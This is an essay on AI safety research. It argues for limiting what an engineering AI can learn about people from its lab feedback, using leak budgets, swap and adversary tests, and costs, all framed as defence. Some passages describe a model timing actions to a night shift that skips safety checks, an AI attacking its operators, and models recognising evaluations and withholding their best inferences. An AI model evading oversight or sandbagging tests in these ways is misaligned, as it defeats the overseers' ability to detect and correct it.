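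The figure in the last row holds only if the order of the results doesn't matter. If each result is either a yield or one of three failure codes, 6,000 results could in principle carry 12,000 bits, even ignoring the yields' values. But if the design and the staff's habits never change, the order is random and only the four totals are informative. There are about 36 billion possible sets of totals, or 35 bits. A varied series of designs could reveal more.

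Köpf and Smith (2010) proved in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* that blinding gives real protection when engineers combine it with bucketing, which allows only a few possible running times. However, such measures can slow a program. In one example from *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019), reducing ten distinguishable classes of timing behaviour to four slowed the program by 39.9%.

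Careful work alone cannot meet some budgets. Suppose the builders decide that after 6,000 yields the AI should have at most a 60% chance of guessing which of two technicians prepared them all. The technicians' average yields could then differ by at most about 0.00013. With the difference of 0.01 used above, a single yield gives the AI a 60% chance. The gatekeeper would have to shuffle or pool the technicians' work, because training could not make two people that similar.

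When the budget runs out, the AI should receive no more results. The builders should fix the number of results before the project starts, because stopping when a measured leak became too large would reveal something about the leak.

### "That Alien Message"

Counting bits gives an upper limit on what the AI can learn about a given fact, but a good enough reasoner might be able to do a great deal with a few bits. Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* makes the best-known case for this. In a world where the average person is far cleverer than in ours, stars begin to flicker at one bit per second. The message stops after about four million bits, but six more instalments follow over several decades. From these, scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Much later, they see the senders making signs with their tentacles, work out the senders' likely evolution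 and psychology, and persuade them to give humanity access to their internet.

The story is an analogy for an AI that thinks much faster and better than its makers. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with. But he thinks people who hear that a limit exists wrongly assume it must be low.

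titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply accepts that the first few frames would rule out a huge number of possible worlds, but argues that far too many would remain. An apple might fall because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The data are also too imprecise. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force about ten billion times weaker than a gentle breeze, and a webcam can't separate the two. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus, shielded from the wind, to measure such a force. Further frames of the same scene would soon add almost nothing.

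Commenters disputed how simple general relativity would look to a superintelligence. One compared the problem to astronomy, where people can infer distant planets from the slight dimming of stars but can't infer the aesthetic tastes of any aliens living on them.

A small experiment in 2022 gave each side some support. The organiser of a forum contest published an unlabelled binary file and gave readers two weeks to work out how it had been generated. They did it in two days. In *alien message contest solution*, the organiser counted this in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The file used a standard number format and contained every number a simple rule had produced. Laboratory results are harder to work from because they are a few measurements from a much larger system. In *Challenge*, the organiser posted a more difficult file, also from a short program, and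 expected nobody to solve it. Both puzzles were for human volunteers, so they are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

### How much of each argument applies to a laboratory?

Titotal's point about precision is much weaker for a laboratory than for a webcam. Averaging 6,000 yields reduces a random error of 0.02 to less than 0.0003. An engineering AI would also know physics from the start, so it could notice an unexplained seven-day pattern without first having to work out gravity. And it would choose its own experiments, so it could isolate variables as scientists do.

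The problem of too many hypotheses remains. An instrument that warms up during the day and a technician who tires could lower the yields in the same way. Averaging more yields would measure the drop more precisely but wouldn't identify its cause. For that, the AI would need an experiment that affected one cause and not the other, and a gatekeeper can refuse to run it. The theorem by Backes and Köpf implies a similar limit. If a bored technician and a frightened one rushed the work in exactly the same way, the AI couldn't tell boredom from fear, no matter how many yields it saw. In practice, the match might not be exact, and a very good reasoner might find the difference.

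The story's scientists had two advantages that an engineering AI would lack. The senders wanted to be understood, as a participant in the forum contest pointed out, and even showed pictures of themselves. The scientists also had minds and a theory of how minds evolve, which let them infer the senders' psychology from a few clues. An engineering AI that had studied evolution might take some of the same steps, so its builders have a reason to leave evolutionary biology out of its training.

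In theory, an AI could work out a useful account of human motives without receiving all of it through the laboratory. Such an account presumably takes far more information than the laws of physics, which Yudkowsky puts at only about 500 bits, according to one commenter on titotal's essay. But with unlimited computing power, the AI could simulate every simple universe and use the results to pick out those containing laboratories like ours. No real computer could do this, though it's unclear how far clever shortcuts could replace brute force.

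### Which facts about people could the AI recover?

Regular rhythms would be the easiest for the AI to detect. Suppose yields were 0.005 lower on Fridays, a quarter of the random error in one result. With 6,000 results spread over a five-day week, the difference would be nearly eight standard errors, so the AI could detect it if it could put the results in order. It could also estimate the minimum number of workers from clusters in the results, as in the example of alternating weeks, although two similar technicians would look like one. Differences in skill or pace would appear as differences between clusters. The AI might represent all this as a hidden variable with a few values and never form the idea of a person. But it would have good reason to suspect that something intelligent was involved, since something had evidently built it and answered its requests.

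It is not obvious that the AI could infer a person's beliefs and motives from experimental data, because many different ones would lead that person to handle a tube in the same way. Learning how to persuade people seems harder still, because the AI would need examples of people responding to what it said, and a list of yields contains none. But laboratories can supply such examples by accident. At Ginkgo, the staff changed their solutions after GPT-5 flagged the variation, and a technician who hurried promising designs would also be responding to the AI. A few bits about how people respond to the AI could be more dangerous than hundreds about pipetting, so the budget should limit them most strictly.

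It is fairly certain that an AI could detect uncorrected rhythms and differences in skill, which takes only ordinary statistics. It is much less certain that the AI could not work out beliefs, motives or methods of persuasion. That claim rests on an argument about what yields can distinguish, and nobody has tested it with a capable AI that knew nothing about people. Even Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data with perfect efficiency, but an AI could fall far short of that and still infer more than its builders expected.

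## How could anyone check that the channel is clean?

A leak budget is only as good as the figures in it, and the figures used so far for technicians' errors and habits are invented. Before connecting an engineering AI to a real laboratory, its builders would have to measure what the finished records reveal. Nobody seems to have done this for an AI's feedback channel, but statisticians, hardware engineers and privacy researchers test for similar leaks. Their methods suggest three tests:

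- In a swap test, different people carry out identical requests, and a program tries to tell their result records apart.
- In an adversary test, a strong AI model that knows a lot about people tries to infer facts about the staff from the records.
- In a planted-trace test, the builders add a known human pattern to the laboratory's work and check whether anyone can still find it in the records.

### Swapping the technicians

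Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse a general way to find out whether two sets of data come from the same source. For two technicians making DNA bars, it would work like this:

1. Both technicians carry out the same requests on the same equipment, in random order, and the gatekeeper produces result records as usual.
2. The tester labels each record with the technician who did the work, shuffles the records and sets some of them aside.
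3. A classifier, meaning a program that learns to sort examples into groups, trains on the rest.
4. The tester counts how often the classifier names the right technician for the records set aside.
5. If the records carry no trace of the technician, the classifier should be right about half the time. The tester calculates how likely its actual score would be by luck.

The records must cover everything the AI would receive, including arrival times and failure codes. The tester should set aside whole batches, because a classifier trained on half a batch might recognise the other half from a shared bottle of solution. The technicians should not know which requests belong to the test, since people who know they are being watched probably take more care.

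The same procedure works for shifts and laboratories. But two laboratories also differ in their instruments and water, so a high score there would not prove that people caused the difference.

### How many results does a swap test need?

Suppose the classifier is right exactly half the time on n results. Its score has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so with one-sided 95% confidence its true accuracy is below 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n. To exclude an accuracy above 51%, the tester needs

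n = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.01)² ≈ 6,800.

In practice, 6,800 is too few. Even if the channel were perfectly clean, the score would land above 50% about half the time, and the tester could not then exclude 51%. The test could also miss a real leak. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the probability of detecting a classifier's true accuracy of 0.5 + ε. With a 5% false-alarm rate it is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²) ),

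where Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. For ε = 0.01 and n = 6,800, the value is almost exactly zero, so the test would detect the leak only half the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 27,000 results, besides those that the classifier trains on. OpenAI's entire project at Ginkgo tested about 36,000 mixtures.

*Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) uses a test of this type to see whether changing how a material is made affects the product. It requires that the 95% confidence intervals for chance and for the classifier's accuracy not overlap. By its formula, distinguishing an accuracy of 51% from chance would take about 38,000 results.

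An accuracy of 51% may sound harmless, but small leaks add up. If the same technician did all the work, an observer who guessed from each result and took the majority would be right 99% of the time after n independent results, where

0.01 = 2.326 × 0.5/√n, so n ≈ 13,500.

| True accuracy on one result | Results a tester needs for a 95% chance of detecting it | Results an observer needs to be 99% sure of a fixed secret |
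|---|---|---|
| 60% | 270 | 130 |
| 55% | 1,080 | 540 |
| 51% | 27,000 | 13,500 |
| 50.1% | 2.7 million | 1.35 million |

In every row, the tester needs about twice as many results as the observer. A test no larger than the project therefore cannot rule out that the AI will learn a secret that stays the same throughout the project. If the test missed an accuracy of 51%, an AI that received 6,000 results could name the technician with 94% confidence. To keep that confidence below 60%, the tester would have to rule out any accuracy above about 50.16%, which would take some 250,000 results even if the classifier scored exactly 50%.

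Assigning tubes to technicians afresh for every request avoids this problem, because a 51% chance of correctly guessing who prepared one tube then stays close to 51%.

The figure of 13,500 also holds only if every result is equally revealing. If instead one record in 50 accidentally included a staff number and the others revealed nothing, the classifier would again score 51%, but an observer would reach 99% after about 200 results. The tester should therefore look at the records on which the classifier was most confident. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest the same step for finding where two datasets differ.

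### Why a pass can mislead

A simple test sometimes needs fewer results than a sophisticated classifier to detect a difference. If the two technicians' yields differ by 0.01, as in the earlier example, a classifier that sees single yields can be right about 60% of the time, and the tester needs about 270 results to detect that. Comparing the technicians' average yields would take about 170. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) warns that this loss of sensitivity may matter when samples are few and signals are weak. However, comparing averages would miss a technician who was right on average but less consistent. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) mentions a test used on computer hardware that can detect other kinds of difference.

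*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) compares ways of estimating how well the best possible observer could guess a secret. One method counts how often each output occurs with each secret. Another finds the most similar earlier output and guesses the secret that produced it. On one simulated system with 10,000 possible outputs, the second method needed 333 examples and counting needed 35,016. On a system designed to mislead the second method, it needed 29,863 and counting needed 22,908. No method can guarantee a good estimate from a limited number of examples, so Cherubin and colleagues recommend trying several.

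The classifier also has to be given more than one result at a time. In the earlier example of a laboratory that reused leftover solution, single results look the same as those from a laboratory that mixed fresh solution, so no classifier could beat 50% accuracy. With pairs of consecutive results, a classifier could reach 59%.

The choice of requests matters just as much. For the two technicians who ruin 1% and 2% of their steps, the best possible classifier would be right 50.5% of the time on one-step experiments but 61% of the time on 40-step experiments. A swap test that used only easy requests would provide little evidence about an AI that asked for difficult ones, so the test should include the most revealing requests that the form allows.

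Hardware engineers have a published standard for a related test. For example, they measure a device's power use while it encrypts one fixed message and while it encrypts random ones, then check whether the measurements differ. *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (Whitnall and Oswald, 2019) explains that the standard relies on this approach alone to judge whether a device is vulnerable to a major class of attacks. But *Rosita++* (2021) points out that a pass applies only to the inputs and the number of measurements used. Other inputs or more measurements could still reveal a leak.

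A tester can also get a misleading answer by checking the score too often. Swap tests on a laboratory would take months, and someone who looked at the score every week and stopped when it fell below 50% would pass many leaky channels. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of results in advance or using a method that allows for repeated looks. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) examines such methods for hardware.

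### Asking a model that knows people

A classifier in a swap test looks only for the difference it was trained on. A language model could look for patterns that the tester had not thought of, because it already knows about lunch breaks, public holidays and tired night shifts. For an adversary test, the tester would:

1. keep a private log of facts about the laboratory, such as who worked when and which deliveries were late
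2. give the model a long series of result records, together with the requests that produced them
3. ask it specific questions, for example whether batch 40 came from the night shift
4. ask the same questions without the records, to find out how well the model does from general knowledge
5. compare both sets of answers with the log.

The improvement due to the records is evidence of a leak. If the tester asks 100 questions and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about five will seem to show a leak by chance, so testing many questions requires a stricter threshold.

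A low score may only mean that the tester asked poor questions. Language models can also often recognise a test from incidental cues. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that all 12 models they examined could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.89, but the result depended on how the question was worded. On two of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the transcripts as evaluations when asked about the motive behind them, but usually did when asked about their origin. A set of questions that earlier researchers had chosen for one model lowered the AUC of other models by up to 0.08.

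Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which they say nobody has tested. A model that recognised an adversary test might likewise withhold its best inferences. The tester should use several models and many wordings, and also train ordinary classifiers to answer the same questions as a check.

### When removed information comes back

A gatekeeper could use a trained program to remove traces of people from the records. Researchers have known since 2018 that such a program's success against the adversary used to train it is an unreliable measure of how well it removes those traces.

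In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to classify the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which had been inferred from dialect and location. During training, a second network, the adversary, tried to predict race from the first network's internal representation, and the first was trained to make those predictions fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new adversary of the same design, which was right 56.0% of the time on the same data and 59.7% on new tweets. Training the first network against five adversaries at once reduced the 56.0% only to 54.8%.

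An accuracy of 56% would be enough to establish a fixed secret with 99% confidence after about 370 independent results.

Methods have improved since then, but not all remove the information completely. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier methods on tweets from the same collection and on biographies labelled by gender. In one set of experiments, the best earlier method still left the attacker 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. The paper's own method brought several kinds of attacker close to chance. It preserved less useful information when race and sentiment were correlated in the data, which is another reason to balance the technicians' work before trying to clean the records.

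Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, observe that earlier methods of this kind leave it unclear whether an attribute is gone or merely harder to recover. Their method compresses a representation so that a second network can rebuild the original from the compressed version and the attribute. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is statistically independent of the attribute, the compressed version has lost the attribute and kept everything else. However, they acknowledge that training on finite data may not achieve either condition.

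All of this work concerns representations inside neural networks, not laboratory records. Still, it suggests that the final test of a gatekeeper that learns to clean records should use new attackers, trained by people who did not help build the gatekeeper.

### Planting a trace

Swap and adversary tests can miss a leak because nobody thought to look for it or because the natural signal was too weak. In a planted-trace test, the builders know what to look for and can make the signal as strong as they like.

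Suppose technicians deliberately pipette badly in 100 of 200 batches, chosen at random, which lowers their yields by 0.03. The tester first checks that the drop is visible in the raw measurements, because otherwise there is nothing for the gatekeeper to remove. The gatekeeper then processes all 200 batches without being told which were pipetted badly. If the errors of different tubes are independent, the difference between the two groups' average yields has a standard error of about 0.0006. Even if the gatekeeper removed 90% of the drop, the remaining 0.003 would be about five standard errors, so the tester would easily find it.

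This is weaker evidence that the gatekeeper also removes 90% of an ordinary technician's much smaller errors, because a gatekeeper may catch obvious mistakes and miss subtle ones.

Privacy researchers have seen something similar. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted texts in collections of film reviews and news articles, trained a language model on each collection and had it write new texts in the same style. They then tried to identify the planted texts from the new texts alone. For the most conspicuous planted texts, such as near-random strings of words, the AUC fell almost to 0.5 (chance), even though the model had memorised them. For natural-looking reviews it was 0.74. The new texts rarely copied more than a few words in a row, and most of the evidence seemed to come from slight changes in how often certain words occurred together.

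A laboratory tester who planted only absurd yields or notes in capital letters could make the same mistake. The planted patterns should resemble ordinary lapses, such as an extra hour on the bench every seventh day. Even then, the test gives only a lower bound on the risk, as Meeus and colleagues say of their own audits.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) also recommends that planted records be realistic and that developers insert them in the training run that produces the final model. The builders of an engineering AI should not follow the second recommendation, because the AI would receive any planted pattern that survived. They could instead rehearse with the same staff, equipment and gatekeeper, and send the records only to the testers.

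### What the tests cannot settle

Swap tests miss habits that every laboratory shares, such as filling in 37 °C when a request leaves the temperature open. Planted traces can help if people can change the habit. During a rehearsal, the staff could fill in 31 °C for half of those requests. If the records then differed, the gatekeeper would evidently be passing on whatever temperature people chose. This method doesn't work for traits that people can't change, such as having human skin or making the kinds of mistakes humans make.

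Adversary tests face Christiano's objection that the adversary must be ignorant of the secret but capable enough to find it. A model can meet both conditions if the secret is who worked on batch 40, because it can know a great deal about people in general without knowing that. But a strong language model will correctly answer whether people make more mistakes when they are tired with or without the records, so the records won't improve its answer, whatever they contain. A model that knew nothing about people could provide a fair test, but it might not understand the question.

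A partial solution is to turn a general fact into one that varies. The builders could invent 16 work routines that no real laboratory uses, such as a pause after every fifth tube, and have the staff follow one at random in each rehearsal. An adversary that could only guess would name the routine correctly one time in 16. A better score would show that the channel can carry information about how people organise their work. The method doesn't work for facts that nobody can vary, such as what people want or fear. A more capable engineering AI might also find a routine that the adversary missed.

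### What a clean-channel claim should say

In *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Usage of Leakage Detection Tests* (2019), Whitnall and Oswald urge hardware testers to state the limits of their methods when they report results. For a laboratory channel, "we found no leak" is too vague to be useful. The claim should name the secrets it covers, since a channel may hide who prepared a tube but reveal when the building closes. It should also describe the observers it covers. In *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020), Romanelli and Palamidessi use a measure of leakage that can represent adversaries with different goals and abilities, because a measure based on a single guess does not suit them all.

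The claim should also state how many results it covers. Suppose a swap test on 27,000 yields, from requests of at most five steps, shows with 95% confidence that none of the classifiers tried can identify which of two technicians produced a yield more than 51% of the time. If one technician does all the work, and the builders want an equally able observer to have at most a 60% chance of naming that person, the claim covers only about 160 results. It would need renewing when the staff, the equipment or the gatekeeper's rules changed, or when a better classifier became available.

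## What does cleaning the channel cost, and does it make the AI safer?

When an experiment fails, scientists often find the reason in details that a gatekeeper would remove, such as who mixed a solution and what looked odd at the time. In *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* (2025), Ben Reinhardt argues that much of science is hands-on work and unwritten knowledge, and that AI systems will need data about it to become capable scientists. The builders of an engineering AI would be withholding some of that data, and one result would be that the AI misdiagnoses some failures.

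### A false lead about magnesium

Suppose the AI wants to know how magnesium affects one design of the DNA bar. It requests six concentrations, from 4 to 24 millimoles per litre, with four tubes at each. A technician mixes one bottle of solution for each concentration but dilutes the last one to a third of the intended concentration. The figures are invented.

| Magnesium requested | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
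|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium in the tubes | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Average yield | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the record contains only the requested concentrations and the yields, the AI sees the yield rise and then fall sharply. With a random error of 0.02 per tube, the drop from 0.75 to 0.50 is about 18 standard errors, so the AI would have no reason to blame chance. But all four tubes came from the same bottle, so their agreement doesn't show that the bottle was right, and shuffling the tubes between technicians would not have helped.

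The AI might also wrongly settle on clumping as the explanation, because magnesium weakens the repulsion between negatively charged DNA strands, and too much of it could make finished bars clump together. It might then spend three batches, or six weeks at 14 days per batch, redesigning the bar's surface to prevent clumping that never happened.

A note saying "I think I diluted bottle 6 twice" would have prevented this. The gatekeeper can repair the record without passing on the note, in either of two ways:

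- **Report a physical parameter.** Somebody measures the magnesium in every bottle, and the record gives the measured figures. The AI then sees two sets of tubes at 8, both with a yield of 0.50, and knows that it still has no result for 24.
- **Repeat the run.** Another technician mixes a new bottle and prepares four more tubes. Their yields come out near 0.78, so the gatekeeper knows that something was wrong with the old ones.

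A repeat can catch faults nobody thought to measure, such as a dirty tube. It will miss equipment faults, such as an inaccurate balance, because the new bottle will have the same error. Measuring the bottles before anyone uses them takes less work than either repair. It requires six measurements, and the technician can remix the bad bottle before the AI receives any sign of the mistake. Telling the AI that it got 8 when it asked for 24 would show the AI that something between the request and the tube makes errors.

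### Tubes, days and hours

The earlier examples give a rough idea of the total price. Shuffling tubes between two technicians meant 56% more tubes for the same precision, about 14% of tubes needed repeating, and each batch needed 16 reference tubes. For 24 results, that comes to

24 × 1.56 × 1.14 + 16 ≈ 59 tubes,

or about two and a half times as many. (An ordinary laboratory would also use some references and repeats, so the true surcharge is smaller.) Fixed release times stretched 40 rounds of experiments from 160 days to 560.

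Labour is harder to estimate. If each batch needs 8 hours for checking its request and record, plus 2 hours from each of two people for translating accidents into physical terms, 250 batches take 3,000 hours, nearly two years' work for one person. Testing could easily take more than that. The swap test that could detect an accuracy of 51% needed 27,000 results, and the whole project has only 6,000.

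Some of this money improves the science, because repeating measurements makes it less likely that a lucky result will mislead the AI, as may have happened at Red Queen Bio.

The most serious drawback may be that the gatekeeper has to diagnose every failure, because the AI never sees the raw data. Even if the AI could read instrument traces better than any person, a project with a superhuman designer would still have to rely on humans for troubleshooting.

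### Four claims behind the safety argument

The case for paying this price depends on four claims:

1. The AI starts without models of people.
2. The laboratory is a main route by which it could acquire them.
3. An AI that knows less about people is less able to manipulate them.
4. The cleaned results still support useful work.

Each is open to a serious objection.

### Could an AI start out ignorant of people?

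Developers can keep most knowledge of a subject out of a language model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject, performed as well as unfiltered models on others, and were strongly resistant to being taught the subject afterwards, through up to 10,000 training steps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medical text a word or word fragment at a time. In their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. *DETER* (2026) is about whether developers can also use the excluded text to make a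 model harder to teach later.

But knowledge about people is harder to filter out than knowledge about virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and their strictest filter removed only 8% to 9% of the documents. A filter for human psychology would have to remove or rewrite nearly every document, because people wrote nearly all of them for other people to read.

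MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes a possible way around this, although MIRI would prefer that nobody try it. A weak AI would translate the facts in medical papers into a special-purpose language, filtering the training data as a gatekeeper filters laboratory feedback. Developers would then train a new AI on the translations alone, so that it learned nothing about psychology or the wider world. MIRI expects this to work only up to a point, because medical facts are "shadows cast by a larger world", and an AI that kept getting better at medicine would eventually start to infer the rest of that world.

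Garrabrant discussed the problem in 2021 with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah thought that learning to reason from humans will usually be the best approach, because it is much easier than discovering reasoning through something like evolution. Garrabrant replied that a program can learn Go without modelling humans, and that developers can draw on people's ideas about how decisions should work without building in much information about people. He admitted that an AI that found its own way of reasoning might think in alien ways, which carries its own risk.

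Nobody seems to have trained a highly capable general AI scientist on data without information about humans, so this claim is a hope about future systems.

### Is the laboratory the leak that matters?

An AI could easily learn more about people from its supervisors than from its laboratory. Shah distinguished feedback on an AI's results from feedback on how it reached them. Results in physics can be nearly independent of the people who report them. If supervisors also judge the reasoning, the information about humans might grow tenfold, he said, though he had made up the number. For an AI that did sales or marketing, the increase might be only 1%, because the task already involves so much information about people.

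Cleaning the results would therefore achieve little if supervisors still corrected the AI's reasoning or gave it internet access. The laboratory becomes a main route for information about humans only after the builders close these other routes.

Once developers have filtered the training data, they need to take as much care with the laboratory's feedback. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI write 1,000 biology questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the right abstract at hand. Models trained on filtered data did well when they received the abstract with the question, so the filtering did not stop them from using information that arrived later. Additional training that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject largely prevented this, but not when attackers retrained the model as well as supplying the abstract.

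This result comes from dangerous biology, and it applies to written notes much better than to a list of yields.

### Does ignorance prevent manipulation?

Research on persuasion gives this claim only mixed support. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponents, but that other large studies found tailoring a message to its reader added little to a strong general prompt. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also calls the findings conflicting, and cites a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation did not help. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the benefit from personalisation was small compared with the gains from larger models and further training.

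The number of claims seems to matter more. In the same study, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive different versions of the AI were. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of such claims could account for much of the AI's advantage over human experts.

This complicates the safety argument, because an engineering AI could fill a report with checkable claims about DNA and might persuade its reviewers to accept a bad design without knowing anything about them. But all of these studies used models that had learned about people from human text, so they show only the effect of adding a few facts about one person. An AI with no idea of people might not know that it had reviewers, or what to persuade them of. The builders could also accept designs from the AI but not arguments.

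Keeping an AI ignorant of humans would not rule out every attack. A participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that an AI that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running it, without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that this was scary, though less scary than an AI that knew about humans, and he was unsure whether a very powerful AI could avoid thinking about agents.

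By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was different: a ban on all thinking about people would be easier to enforce than a rule about its purpose. He thought that with perhaps 20 years' work, researchers might learn to tell an AI that was thinking about physics from one that was thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling an AI that models people for good purposes from one that models them to manipulate them.

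I think the best reason to keep the laboratory channel clean is that alarms from a monitor that looks for human models would be more likely to indicate a real problem. If the yields depend on who did the work, the AI has an innocent reason to represent the technicians, and the monitor will keep raising the alarm.

### Could such an AI still do useful work?

Shah had earlier argued that avoiding human models must reduce an AI's performance. He reasoned that each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things an AI might do, so the most useful AI will be the one that receives and correctly interprets the most bits. An AI with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, and he expected a limit on how useful an AI could be without that understanding.

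For the DNA bars, this limit seems high enough. People can decide what they want and give the AI a specification. A specification that lists 20 properties, such as length and stiffness, each to about one part in a thousand, contains about 200 bits, and the AI can meet it without modelling the people who chose those properties.

The limit matters more if the AI is supposed to change the world's situation. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that even a complete solution to atomically precise manufacturing would not obviously lead to a better future. Garrabrant gave a small but non-negligible probability that AI without human models could "save the world", and suggested it might do so by producing something like brain-scanning technology. Shah would bet against it, though not with 99% confidence.

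### What the overseers lose

Shah's other main objection is that keeping an AI from learning about people means giving up a safety measure, judging the AI's reasoning, that could prevent a great deal of harm. An AI that learns to satisfy its judges is likely to learn about them.

Garrabrant accepted that oversight puts information about people into an AI. He replied that the two approaches have different risks, and that researchers should work on both because he was satisfied with neither. He also imagined people watching an AI's thoughts closely to make sure it did not reason about humans. Watching doesn't have to teach the AI anything, as long as nobody trains it on what they see. But rejecting the versions that fail inspection would still slowly select for ones that pass, as happens when people reject flawed designs.

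Shah mostly accepted that ignorance of humans would keep an AI somewhat smarter than people from successfully betraying them. He was far more frightened of using this approach on an AI with no limit on its intelligence. Such an AI would probably want more resources, so it would have a reason to study the outside world, and it could quickly learn about people and then turn on them. Garrabrant answered that he did not want anyone to use the approach forever.

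An engineering AI kept ignorant of humans also cannot foresee whom its work might hurt. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a design that has no goals or awareness of its own situation but does have knowledge of the world, including people. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, a nonprofit developing the idea, describes how the system uses that knowledge as a safeguard. If a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, the system first estimates how likely an answer is to lead to harm, and doesn't answer if the risk is too high. The engineering AI could not make that estimate, so its gatekeeper would have to make it instead.

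LawZero's design would also treat laboratory notes differently, recording a direct measurement as a fact and almost anything else as something a particular person said at a particular time and place. The AI would therefore receive the technician's lunch note with the technician's name attached.

### Security through obscurity

Christiano worried more broadly that hiding humans from an AI would make safety depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps getting better. He compared this to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. He thought some leakage was inevitable because anything people make contains clues to how they think. He wrote that a moderate amount might be fine but would make him "quite uncomfortable".

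This objection does not apply to some parts of a clean channel. For example, the fresh lists that assign tubes to technicians resemble cryptographic keys because they are random and easy to replace. Even an extremely intelligent AI cannot work out today's list from last month's yields. Christiano distinguished hiding a key from hiding the details of a protocol.

Human nature is much more like the protocol. It stays the same throughout the project, nobody can replace it after a leak, and an AI might work out parts of it from evolutionary biology or from its own design. Christiano's objection seems right here. The builders could respond by keeping the AI's abilities fixed and ending the project at the first sign that it models people. MIRI's proposal includes a similar rule, which forbids trying one patch after another until the warning sign disappears. Christiano could imagine returning to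 hiding information if other approaches failed.

### Competitors

In the 40-round example, a rival that sent raw results to an unrestricted AI would finish 400 days earlier. Its AI could also negotiate with suppliers and write to customers.

Shah therefore thought that avoiding human models would matter mainly if countries coordinated very strongly, or if one project was so far ahead that it could accept a weaker AI. He considered the second case particularly unlikely. He guessed that a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. When a reader later asked why companies would choose safer methods over the cheapest ones, Shah replied that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives. He expected Garrabrant to say that any plan will involve some hard step.

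MIRI's proposal avoids the problem by assuming a single international project, with all other development banned and no time pressure. Even then, MIRI believes that most ways of running the project would kill everyone if it succeeded in building powerful AI, and MIRI would rather shut the project down.

The competitor objection is weaker against measures that impose little burden. For example, leaving staff names out of a record delays nobody. A cloud laboratory could also apply the same rules to all its customers so that none lost ground to another, though this would not stop a rival from building its own laboratory.

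### Models that have already read about people

Today's leading models learned from human text, so the claim that the AI starts without models of people is false for them. Cleaning the laboratory channel cannot remove what they already know about humans, and deleting every 37 °C from their results would waste effort.

A gatekeeper can still hide facts about a particular laboratory, which may be more useful to a model that already has information about people than to one that doesn't. If a model trained on human text learned that the night shift skips a safety check, and it had some reason to evade its overseers, it could wait for that shift to act. Hiding which designs the reviewers liked would also help keep their judgement independent. The persuasion studies suggest that hiding personal details would do less to limit the model's persuasiveness.

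| Measure | For a model trained on human text | For an AI that starts without models of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out names, free-text notes and reviewers' reactions | Worth doing, since it costs little | Essential |
| Hide working hours and staffing | Worth doing if they reveal when oversight is weak | Essential |
| Assign tubes at random for every request | Worth doing for better data | Essential |
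| Remove round numbers and habitual temperatures | Pointless | Possibly useful |
| Stockpile materials to hide shortages | Rarely worth the cost | Possibly useful |

The cheap measures work only if the model has no easier way to get the same information. GPT-5 had internet access from the fourth step at Ginkgo, and a model with that access may find the staff's names and job titles online. A model trained on human text also needs fewer results to recognise a laboratory's habits than an AI that has to discover such patterns for itself, so its builders should let less information leak about each local secret.
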